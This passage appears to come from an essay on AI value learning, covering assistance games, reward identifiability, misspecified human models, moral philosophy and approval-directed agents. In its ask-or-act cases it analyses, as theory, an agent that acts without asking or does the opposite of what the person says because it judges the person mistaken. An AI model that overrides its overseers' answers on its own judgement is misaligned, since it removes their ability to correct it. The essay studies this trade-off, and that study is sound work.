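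The drinks example passes this test. For the states "wants tea" and "wants coffee", the answer "tea" has the list (0.9, 0.1) and the answer "coffee" has (0.1, 0.9). Serving tea has the rewards (1, 0), which equal 1.125 times the first list minus 0.125 times the second. Applying the same weights to the opening forecasts of 0.58 and 0.42 gives 1.125 × 0.58 − 0.125 × 0.42 = 0.6, as before. Baisero and Amato also prove that translation works in the other direction, since any reward defined on forecasts in the finite problems they study has an exact equivalent defined on hidden states.

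### The two conditions

The argument needs θ to be identifiable from the person's responses. Under the noisy-choice formula with a known β, comparisons between whole courses of events identify θ as far as it matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that each long-run share of choices corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward. For example, someone who picks tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time values it more by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 when β is 1. Unlimited comparisons therefore fix every difference and leave open only a constant added to all the rewards, which cannot change which action is best. The condition fails in many other cases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well.

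The argument also requires that the person's responses not depend on what the agent does. More precisely, in Cai and colleagues' table, the agent's choices determine which cells it sees but do not change what the cells contain. If they did, each way the agent might behave would produce a different series of future responses, and there would be no single record from which to calculate θ.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that in an assistance game, the person's best strategy generally depends on the agent's current beliefs as well as on θ. A person who knows that the agent already expects "tea" may choose different words from one who knows that the agent has no idea. The agent's earlier behaviour can therefore affect later answers. Whether the agent would gain by steering those answers is a separate question.

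A weaker version of the condition, which is easier to meet, requires only that the rule linking circumstances and θ to responses stay fixed. The person's behaviour can still vary with circumstances, including those the agent has brought about. For example, an agent that builds a wall too high will cause the person to remove a block, but the person was already disposed to remove a block from a wall that high before the agent built anything. Under this version, the agent forecasts what the person would do in each situation it might create, and the drinks agent's "long-run share of answers" becomes a collection of shares, one for each kind of situation.

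### Answers, choices and corrections

Exchangeability is too strong a judgement for a collection that mixes different kinds of response. Suppose the drinks agent also notices when the person sends back a cup of tea. Under its response model, a person who wants tea sends the cup back 5 per cent of the time, and a person who wants coffee does so 70 per cent of the time. Spoken answers and reactions to a cup are then like tosses of two different coins, and the order of responses is uninformative only within each kind. The agent's forecasts are therefore partially exchangeable, with a joint prior over the long-run shares of both kinds of response.

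In this example the joint prior has only two points.

| What the agent calls it | Share of "tea" answers | Share of tea cups sent back | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants tea | 90% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Wants coffee | 10% | 70% | 0.4 |

At first, the agent assigns a probability of 0.31 to the person sending back a cup of tea. After one spoken answer of "coffee", that probability rises to 0.61, although the agent has not yet served anything.

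A forecaster with no notion of wants could give some probability to a person who nearly always asks for tea and usually sends it back. The reward hypotheses in the joint prior exclude that combination, so the agent can learn a lot from a single answer about how the person will respond to a cup of tea. On the predictive reading, "wants tea" summarizes a pattern of expectations about many kinds of behaviour.

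Jeon and colleagues extend this pattern to more kinds of feedback. Their formulas cover pushes, the off switch, comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and praise, and the same reward function appears in each. A tidy row of shoes by the door also counts as evidence of what people want, because someone made the effort to arrange them.

An agent will sometimes face new situations. Fortini and Petrone report that de Finetti also anticipated this. He remarked that the kinds of trial may form a continuum, as when people toss a coin at different temperatures, and that a forecast will then typically concern a kind nobody has tried, so all the information for it is indirect. Similarly, if an agent has never offered the person cocoa, its forecast depends heavily on how its joint prior links cocoa with tea. The forecaster has to supply such links. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a joint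 prior exists but does not determine which one is sensible, and a designer may find it easiest to choose one by thinking about what people want. The reading permits this, because it allows parameters as tools for constructing forecasts.

### Forecasting and valuing in AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built their Minecraft assistant with AssistanceZero, which calculates forecasts and values separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and the score. The Minecraft assistant can't calculate what the person will do next or how much reward a step will bring, because both depend on a house plan hidden from it, so it uses a neural network with a memory of the game so far to estimate four quantities.

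| What the network predicts | How planning uses it |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant's own best next action | To decide which actions to explore first |
| The total reward still to come | To score the position where a simulation stops |
| The block type at each location in the finished house | To calculate the expected reward of a simulated step |
| The person's next action | To supply the person's moves in a simulation |

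In each simulation, the system picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the forecast and works out what the building would then look like. It calculates the reward for that step by averaging over the possible plans. A correct block is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1, so if the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The simulation stops at the first position the system has not yet examined. The system estimates the future reward from that position and uses it to revise its estimates for the earlier steps. After many simulations, it favours the actions it has explored most.

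The system evaluates the person's simulated move with the probabilities it would have after seeing that move, because the move reveals something about the plan, but it evaluates its own move with the probabilities it had beforehand, because it chose that move without seeing the plan. Imagined responses therefore change the imagined posterior just as hearing "coffee" changed the drinks agent's posterior.

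Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant, AssistanceZero, in 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training. A simulated person who worked alone completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the pair completed 80 per cent and the person needed 158 actions. The best version of a standard learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together from the rewards alone, reduced the person's actions only to 191.

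In another comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict a person's actions without seeing the house plan, and let it take those actions itself when it was confident, as autocomplete does for a programmer. It built 2.3 per cent of the house. Further training to imitate an expert human assistant raised this to 2.9 per cent, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. The imitators were also trained without planning, so their lack of a reward posterior may explain only part of the gap. Still, an agent that does what it expects the person to do follows a different rule from one that uses this expectation to work out what would help.

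Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. One based purely on imitation was the best at predicting a real person's next action, but its small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes it had built only 41 per cent of a house, while real people had built 80 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning, the type behind the most useful assistants, was slightly worse at predicting the next action but built 75 per cent. This fits Cai and colleagues' point that an agent needs good forecasts of whole series, which accurate next-step forecasts do not guarantee if their errors build up.

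Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones.

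A defender of the predictive reading can describe all of this without mentioning anyone's hidden reward, by treating the prediction about the finished house as a forecast of which blocks the person would leave standing. But the network learned to make that prediction by comparing its output with the plans themselves, which the game stores. Designers of an assistant for real people would have to use people's responses instead of the plans, and both conditions would then matter.

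### What the forecasts leave to the designer

On the predictive reading, the agent's probabilities are about human responses, which people can observe. The agent is still meant to take the action with the highest expected reward. To do that, it needs a reward value for each action under each possible pattern of responses, and the forecasts do not include these values.

Suppose a second drinks agent makes the same forecasts as the first. Both count a wanted drink as 1 and an unwanted tea as 0, but the second counts an unwanted coffee as −6, because a person who didn't want it may lie awake. After one answer of "coffee", the first agent serves coffee. For the second, coffee is now worth 0.857 − 6 × 0.143 = 0 and tea is worth 0.143, so it serves tea. Because their forecasts are the same, no further answers to "tea or coffee?" could show which agent has the right values.

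The equivalence argument therefore compares two descriptions of an agent whose values are already in place. If its two conditions hold, the agent does not need the claim that people have reward functions. The argument does not show that the claim is false, and it gives no reason to replace expected reward with predicted approval. That would be a new rule for choosing actions, and designers would have to defend it on other grounds.

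## The view that the reward says more than any forecast of responses

An agent can replace its reward posterior with forecasts only if the person's responses identify the reward. Critics of the predictive reading think this condition usually fails. They argue that two agents can agree about everything a person will ever say and still have good reason to act differently, because they disagree about how far to trust the answers. A philosophical objection, which applies even to perfect forecasts, is that predicting people will approve of something is not the same as judging it good.

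### The same forecast, opposite decisions

An agent is considering an act that is worth +2 to a person if it is good for them and −3 if it is bad. It can act at once, or it can ask first and do what the person says. Leaving things alone is worth 0. (The off-switch game presents a similar choice.)

In case A, the agent thinks the act is good with probability 0.66 and believes that the person always answers correctly. If it acts at once, it expects 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 × 3 = 0.30. It should ask, because it will then go ahead only when the act is good, and so expects 0.66 × 2 = 1.32.

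In case B, the agent thinks that the act is good with probability 0.9 and that the person is wrong about it with probability 0.3. The mistake would be lasting, such as a false belief, so a person who is wrong would give the same wrong answer every time. The agent will hear "yes" if the act is good and the person is right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, or if the act is bad and the person is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.50 and asking is worth 0.63 × 2 − 0.03 × 3 = 1.17, so the agent should act without asking.

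| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the act is good | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Probability that the person is wrong | 0 | 0.30 |
| Forecast of one "yes" | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Forecast of a hundred "yes" answers in a row | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Value of acting at once | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Value of asking and obeying | 1.32 | 1.17 |

Repeating the question doesn't help distinguish the two cases. In both, the agent expects an unbroken run of either "yes" or "no", with the same probabilities, so de Finetti's theorem gives both the same prior over the long-run share of "yes" answers. The person's mistake in case B is lasting, so repeated answers can't establish whether the act was good. They could if the person made a fresh mistake 30 per cent of the time, because the share of "yes" answers would then settle near 70 or 30 per cent, depending on whether the act was good.

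The agent in case B loses by asking because it has to obey the answer. After a "no", the act is still good with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79 per cent, so an agent that could ignore the answer would go ahead. For that agent, asking would be worth 1.50, the same as acting at once.

Many other beliefs produce the same forecast. The chance of a lasting mistake can be anything from 0 to 34 per cent if the probability that the act is good rises enough to keep the forecast at 0.66, but asking is the better choice only while the chance of a lasting mistake is below about 25 per cent. An agent that believes the person is always wrong, and that the act is good with probability 0.34, also forecasts "yes" at 0.66, but it does best to ask and then do the opposite of what the person says.

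If the only responses are answers to this one question, then under the predictive reading all these agents hold the same belief, so the reading cannot explain why one should ask and another should act.

### Wants and mistakes

In the comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2016), Jessica Taylor gave the example of an agent that is unsure whether people like apples or only act as if they do because they are irrational. People behave the same either way, so the agent could not learn which is true from any amount of data.

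Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this is. They suppose that the agent already knows what a person would do in every situation, so its forecasts are perfect and more observation would teach it nothing. The agent then tries to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function will fit if the agent pairs it with a planner that ignores the reward and simply produces the observed behaviour.

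Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as an added constant or a change of scale. Other ambiguity disappears if the agent watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between what a person wants and what they do by mistake can remain however many environments the agent watches, and it affects what the agent should do. Whatever the agent does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

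When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reward and planner together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They find that several absurd explanations are simple by this measure.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | By a fixed routine that ignores rewards |
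| To do exactly what they do in each situation | Always takes the best immediate option |
| To avoid doing what they do in each situation | Always takes the worst immediate option |

A programmer could write any of these by adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour. No reward and planner that fit the behaviour can be much shorter, because together they are enough to compute it. A sensible explanation has to include more. For example, psychologists have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, though they argue for this only informally.

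They do prove that every sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity. In the mirror image, the person wants the opposite of what the sensible explanation says they want, and reliably pursues the opposite of what they want, like the person who is always wrong about the act. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible explanation the shortest program, but they would first need to know which explanation was sensible.

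People still judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs not learnable from observation alone about which rewards are likely and which choices are reasonable. They connect this with David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

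A defender of the predictive reading can use the same result. If complete knowledge of behaviour still leaves many rewards possible, perhaps the agent has nothing further to know. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues along these lines that social norms can explain everything that theories of preference explain, without a utility function inside each person. This may well be the better account of human psychology. But the agent in cases A and B still has to decide whether to ask, and to do that it needs a view about whether the person is making a mistake.

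### When the response model is wrong

Designers usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming a response model, most often the noisy-choice formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model will never be entirely right outside very narrow domains, because fully explaining how preferences lead to behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science. They add that the inferred reward must match what a person wants if the machine is to serve that person's preferences, but need not if the machine only has to imitate them.

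It is hard to measure the damage done by a wrong model, because nobody knows people's true reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people for their reward functions would not solve this, since researchers would first have to know which biases affect the replies. They instead simulated people with known rewards and known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. When the agent treated these people as noisily rational, it inferred their rewards so poorly that it could have done better by keeping its prior. In one case, a short-sighted walker headed for a nearby reward because a better one was too far off to notice, and the agent concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good.

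If the agent assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree, it often recovered much of the loss. Some biases even helped if the agent modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all of them, so the agent learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, which removed about half of the agent's uncertainty.

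Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for tasks with continuous actions, even an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong reward. Their proof relies on people who differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data. In their example, people with certain rewards favour a tiny range of actions around the observed one by a factor of a billion.

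Ordinary biases are rarely so well suited to misleading the agent. Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model, provided that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They tested this with ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad, whose position the agent had to infer from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers brought the agent's model closer to how people flew, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. They could check this because they had chosen the position and told the players what to aim for.

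*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task's objective, a reward learned from the demonstrations carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own reward.

More data will not correct a wrong model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers people comparing two chatbot answers. If they split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious flaw that is hard to spot. The noisy-choice formula treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

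Uneven attention can reverse a ranking, as in this example adapted from Xing. Answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice how B differs from C but barely notice the other differences. A beats B about 52 per cent of the time, and beats C just as often, while B beats C 62 per cent of the time. If people compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 105 comparisons, B about 110 and C about 85. When every pair is compared equally often, the formula ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B above A, although the majority chose the better answer in every pair. Xing also found signs of inconsistency in real votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes contained cycles beyond what chance would produce, and no single reward function can represent these cycles.

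### Carrying a reward to a new situation

A wrong reward can also give only correct forecasts, as long as the situation stays the same. Suppose a person at a junction turns left to a café 73 per cent of the time and right to a library otherwise. The noisy-choice formula with β = 1 gives these frequencies if the café is worth 1 and the library 0. It gives the same frequencies if both places are worth 0 and turning left is itself worth 1.

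Now builders swap the café and the library. The first reward function implies that the person will turn left only 27 per cent of the time. The second still implies 73 per cent, which is also how often an agent that copied the old choices would turn left. Every observation from before the swap supports both reward functions equally, but only the first would help the person get coffee.

The second reward moves the value of the café onto the turn that leads there. An agent can always do this. It assigns any number h(s) to each state s and replaces the original reward r with

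r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. In the example, h is 1 at the café and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1. Whatever the person gains from the added term on the way into a state is subtracted on the way out, so the same behaviour remains best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result: someone's behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to a change of this kind.

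Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two research traditions that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version, dates from the 1980s and uses nearly the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning. It has been applied to Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the world's highest. Because the tax had hardly varied, past records were of little use for predicting the effects of a cut. Gillingham and co-authors inferred Danish drivers' preferences about cars and simulated their behaviour under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

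Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed completely under one learning method, which had in effect trained it to imitate. It learned to crawl using the reward from a second method, which tried to separate the reward from the way the robot moved.

These successes depend on assumptions that remove the ambiguity. A common one fixes the value of some action in advance. For example, in a study of people who read serialised fiction online, the researchers assumed that giving up the story was worth 0 and measured everything else against that. If such an assumption is wrong, the reward may fit past behaviour perfectly and still give bad predictions. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car trained on city traffic could then fail in the countryside, just as an imitator would. *Efficient Inference for Inverse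 Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that some conclusions are safe because they are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

The argument from new situations shows that a reward can contain more than a record of past choices. It does not show that a reward contains more than a forecast, because the person's turn after the swap is also a response. An agent that could forecast choices at every possible junction would know the right reward, or nearly so. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for people who follow the noisy-choice formula, choices in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

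An agent still needs a way to forecast responses to situations without precedent. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never done anything that would show it. He is equally sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want one, because a scorpion threatens health, which almost everyone values. He is inferring one value from another. An agent that sees a woman get a flu vaccine and records "vaccination is rewarding" has missed her reason, which is to avoid flu. If it understood that reason, it could predict her reaction to a new drug that prevents flu more effectively.

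De Font-Reaulx defines how much someone values an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. This definition suits defenders of the predictive reading well. However much the agent reasons about health and flu, they can say that its conclusions are forecasts of such judgements.

### Considered answers and later regret

They can use the same strategy to reply to cases A and B. The agents in these cases agree about one kind of response, so the obvious remedy is to consider other kinds. Suppose each agent also forecasts how the person would feel a year later if the agent went ahead regardless of the person's answer, and suppose that the person is always right by then.

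| First answer | A year later | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | Glad | 66% | 63% |
| "Yes" | Regrets it | 0% | 3% |
| "No" | Glad | 0% | 27% |
| "No" | Regrets it | 34% | 7% |

The two agents now disagree about something a person could observe. The first expects a 34 per cent chance of regret if it acts at once, and the second expects a 10 per cent chance. Each can find its best decision from its own column by counting +2 for an act the person is later glad of and −3 for one they regret. The results are the same as before, and the calculation uses no hidden reward.

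Other observations help too. Xing found that in a set of visual comparisons, people's response times carried information about the size of a difference that their choices alone did not. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person thinks. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident manner that he will. Observing her reasoning could reveal which, but the observer would have to interpret its steps.

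Widening the observations therefore lets the predictive reading handle the original example, but a similar difficulty arises with a third agent whose forecasts match the case B column exactly. This agent thinks the first answers are always right and the later ones are unreliable, because people tend to come to accept what they can't undo. It gives the act a 0.66 probability of being good, so it should ask, which has an expected value of 1.32, against 0.30 for acting without asking. The agent in case B should act, even though both agents make the same forecasts of the person's answers, now and in a year, because they disagree about which answer to believe.

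A defender can propose a third response to settle the matter, perhaps what the person would say after taking time to compare both answers. An agent that acted directly on its forecast of such a response would be close to an approval-directed agent. But the third response is open to the same doubt. The designers eventually have to decide which responses count as the person's considered view and which count as mistakes, and they cannot settle that by forecasting more responses.

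Economists have reached a similar conclusion about training on human ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts that the method can produce useful systems, but argues that optimising for people's preferences counts as measuring their welfare only if something beyond the fit to their choices justifies that interpretation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the related point that "reward" can mean different things in two methods that produce identical behaviour.

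### Predicting approval and judging something good

De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it does little harm. An agent could forecast both what this person will ask for and what they would ask for if they knew the facts, but those forecasts would not settle which request the agent should serve.

Expressivists in moral philosophy have a general explanation of why forecasts leave such questions open. They hold that someone who calls a thing good is expressing an attitude rather than describing anyone's attitudes, even their own. A fan who cheers for a team similarly expresses support without stating that the team has supporters. Two pollsters can agree about all the responses they expect to a law, including approval from 80 per cent of voters, and still disagree about whether the law is good.

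A. J. Ayer defended an early version of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Like de Finetti, he dismissed claims that could not be tested by experience. He could have made value judgements testable by treating "this is good" as a report that people approve, but he rejected this because people can say without contradiction that something generally approved of is bad, or that they themselves approve of some bad things. He concluded that value judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false.

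Simon Blackburn, in *Spreading the Word* (1984), set out to explain why people nevertheless talk as though such judgements could be true. On his account, someone who says that kicking dogs would be fine if everyone approved of it is expressing an attitude that lets approval settle the matter. Most people reject that attitude, since they object to the kicking because of the dog's pain. Allan Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), compares judgements about what one ought to do with plans. A person at the junction who learns that she turns left 73 per cent of the time still has to decide which way to go.

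An expressivist can accept much of the predictive reading. The agent's probabilities may well be forecasts, and there may be no reward function inside the person for them to describe. But the choice of which responses to trust, and the values of +2 and −3, would express the commitments of whoever built the agent. Expressivists think the purpose of whatever goes beyond prediction is to guide action, whereas de Finetti regarded it as empty.

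Schwarz similarly treats talk of a coin's bias as expressing a forecast, but later tosses can show that the forecast was poor. A commitment to protect smokers from their false beliefs can't be tested in a comparable way. Smokers may resent the protection or be grateful for it, but whether either reaction should count against the commitment is itself a question of value.

Expressivism has trouble explaining the posterior in case B, however, where the agent is 90 per cent sure that the act is good. Michael Smith objected in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002) that value judgements vary both in how confident people are and in how much they think is at stake, while a desire has only its strength to represent both. Gibbard's theory offers a possible answer. He represents a state of mind as a set of combinations, each pairing a way the world might be with a complete plan for what to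 do in it. Someone who is undecided still has more than one combination left. A defender could assign probabilities to these combinations, and the 90 per cent would be the total probability of those whose plans favour the act. The figure would then combine doubt about the facts with indecision about what to do, and only the doubt about the facts could be a forecast.

### Value as a fact about responses

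David Lewis took nearly the opposite view in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He held that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defined valuing something as wanting to want it, so an addict who wants a drug but wishes not to want it does not value it. Conditions are ideal when the person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning they have vividly imagined what it would be like for it to be real.

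If Lewis is right, facts about value are facts about responses, so the predictive reading is correct about value as well as about the agent's probabilities. The agent's 90 per cent is a forecast of how the person would respond to the act after fully imagining it. The pollsters, on this view, disagree about what people would value if they understood the law better than voters do. The smoker's case fits too, since someone who has vividly imagined years of lung disease will probably not want to want cigarettes.

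This version of the reading requires much more than forecasts of choices and corrections. The addict's choices are a poor guide to what the addict values. Nobody ever achieves the fullest possible acquaintance with anything, so no one will observe the response that matters. De Finetti might have tolerated this, given Berkovitz's evidence that he accepted highly idealised checks. But the agent would have to learn about ideal responses from ordinary ones, so it would need a response model that relates the two. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to that model as much as to any other.

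Lewis acknowledged an apparent consequence of his theory that troubles many readers. People could have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze even under ideal conditions, and the theory seems to imply that these would then have been good. One can avoid this implication by counting only the dispositions people actually have, but Lewis thought this made the worry harder to state but did not remove it. Anyone who shares the worry can use Blackburn's reply about the dogs.

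Lewis's theory at least identifies what the two agents disagree about. They should ask whether the first answer or the later one is closer to what the person would value with the fullest acquaintance. The later answer seems closer because the person has lived with the result for a year, unless the person has merely stopped imagining the alternative. An expressivist could give the same advice, but would regard deferring to the better-acquainted person as another commitment that the designers have to make and defend.

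## The view that the agent should act on predicted approval

An agent that does not know which of a person's answers to trust could leave that judgement to the person too. It would forecast how the person would rate each possible action after careful thought, then take the action with the highest forecast rating. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed such an agent in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital. Many researchers expected advanced machines to pursue goals, so they looked for ways to make those goals agreeable to people. Christiano asked whether a machine could be just as useful without pursuing a goal.

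### The rule

Christiano calls the person, or overseer, Hugh and the agent Arthur. If H(a) is the rating Hugh would give to action a after considering it at length, Arthur chooses the a that maximises

E[ H(a) | everything Arthur has observed ]

Because Arthur acts on a forecast of Hugh's approval, Hugh seldom has to rate anything. He can oversee many agents at once and spend his day on other things.

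The designers still have to tell a program what "the rating Hugh would give" means. How they do this depends on what their prediction software can handle. In the easiest case, it can assign a probability to any sentence in plain language. They ask it to predict what Hugh would answer if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good action a is, on a scale from 0 to 1. To replace Hugh with a wiser overseer, they only have to reword the question.

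Other software might handle only exact mathematical statements, such as a claim that a given algorithm returns a given output. The designers would then need an exact formula for Hugh's approval on reflection. Christiano had drafted such formulas but was hesitant about them. He expected real machines to share some human concepts but not all, so designers would work somewhere between plain language and mathematics.

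In the hardest case, the software can only learn from examples. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval and records what its sensors show next. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions Arthur did not take. If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will enter later, so it forecasts the rating Hugh would enter if he entered one. Christiano thought this version promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

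### The bridge

Honest ratings can still lead Arthur to make very bad decisions. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It also believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back, so it crosses. These ratings lead Arthur to maximise its chance of choosing the best action, however terrible the rare mistake would be.

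One remedy is for Hugh to judge Arthur by what it knew. He would rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, so a lucky gamble would still get a low rating. Alternatively, Hugh's ratings could reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a safe crossing is 1 unit better than turning back, and a collapse is 1,000 units worse than turning back. On a scale from 0 for a collapse to 1 for a safe crossing, turning back gets 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

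| Rating scheme and action | If the bridge holds (99%) | If it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action only: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Best action only: turn back | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Stakes included: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Stakes included: turn back | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The ratings for crossing are the same under both schemes. Arthur turns back under the second because Hugh now treats needless caution as a very small mistake. Arthur would still cross if a collapse were less than 99 times as bad as a safe crossing is good.

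Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, which would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking. But once Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes, they contain much of the information that a reward function would.

### Ratings of actions and values of outcomes

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, gives a formal model that shows how close the two approaches can come. His overseer rates each action by the expected value of a utility function U, which measures how good a history of the world is. The overseer knows everything the agent knows and perhaps more. If both calculate expectations in the ordinary way, then

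E[ E[ U | a, what the overseer knows ] | a ] = E[ U | a ]

The left side is the rating the agent expects for action a, and the right side is the utility it expects from a. They are equal because a forecaster cannot expect better information to move her estimate in a particular direction. So with an ideally informed overseer, maximising approval is the same as maximising utility.

The agents can act differently when the person overseeing them is mistaken. In cases A and B, the agent makes the same forecast of the person's answer about an act worth +2 if good and −3 if bad. An agent in an assistance game asks first in case A, where the person is always right. It acts at once in case B, where it is 90 per cent sure the act is good but the person may be persistently wrong.

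Now suppose the person is the overseer of an approval-directed agent, rates actions on the same scale, and would keep any mistaken belief no matter how long he thought. His ratings depend only on whether he believes the act is good, so in both cases the expected rating is 0.30 for acting at once and 1.32 for asking, as in case A. The approval-directed agent therefore always asks. It doesn't need to decide how far to trust the overseer, because it chooses actions only by his expected ratings.

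If a few hours of thought would remove the mistake, the ratings in case B change. After that thought, the overseer would approve of the act with probability 0.9. He would also know that people's immediate answers can be wrong.

| Case B | Acting at once | Asking and obeying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value of the outcome | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Expected rating if the mistake survives thought | 0.30 | 1.32 |
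| Expected rating if thought removes the mistake | 1.50 | 1.17 |

Under the predictive reading, the assistance-game agent forecasts the person's responses, uses those forecasts to calculate a reward for each outcome, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The approval-directed agent forecasts how the overseer would rate each action. Its designers don't have to supply the values of +2 and −3, because the overseer has already taken them into account, but they do have to specify who the overseer is and how long he thinks. These choices determine which of a person's responses count as mistakes, which more forecasts could not settle.

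### Inferring goals in order to predict approval

An approval-directed agent can still use a reward posterior. Critics told Christiano that goals are easier to learn than a separate verdict on every action, and that records of human behaviour are plentiful while ratings of a machine's decisions are expensive. He replied in *Learn policies or goals?*, another Arbital essay, by asking the reader to imagine seeking the approval of an alien overseer. A simple strategy would be to watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they value, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent could do the same with people.

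The agent would need few ratings for this. It would need some to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes he desires. It could then learn which outcomes he desires mainly by watching people in many different situations. De Finetti accepted parameters as devices for making forecasts, and the inferred reward serves as such a device here.

Christiano argues that the agent should therefore earn approval at least as well as one that only infers goals. It can also do better, because it treats the inferred reward as an approximation and departs from it when it predicts that people would object to the consequences. For example, an agent that has watched someone drink coffee might infer a reward under which a tenth cup is better than nothing, but it won't serve that cup if it predicts that the person would object.

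An assistance-game agent can also learn from a predicted objection, but only if one of the reward functions it considers would explain the objection. If none would, the agent still has to choose the best action according to some mixture of wrong rewards. The approval-directed agent can act on the objection without a reward function that explains it.

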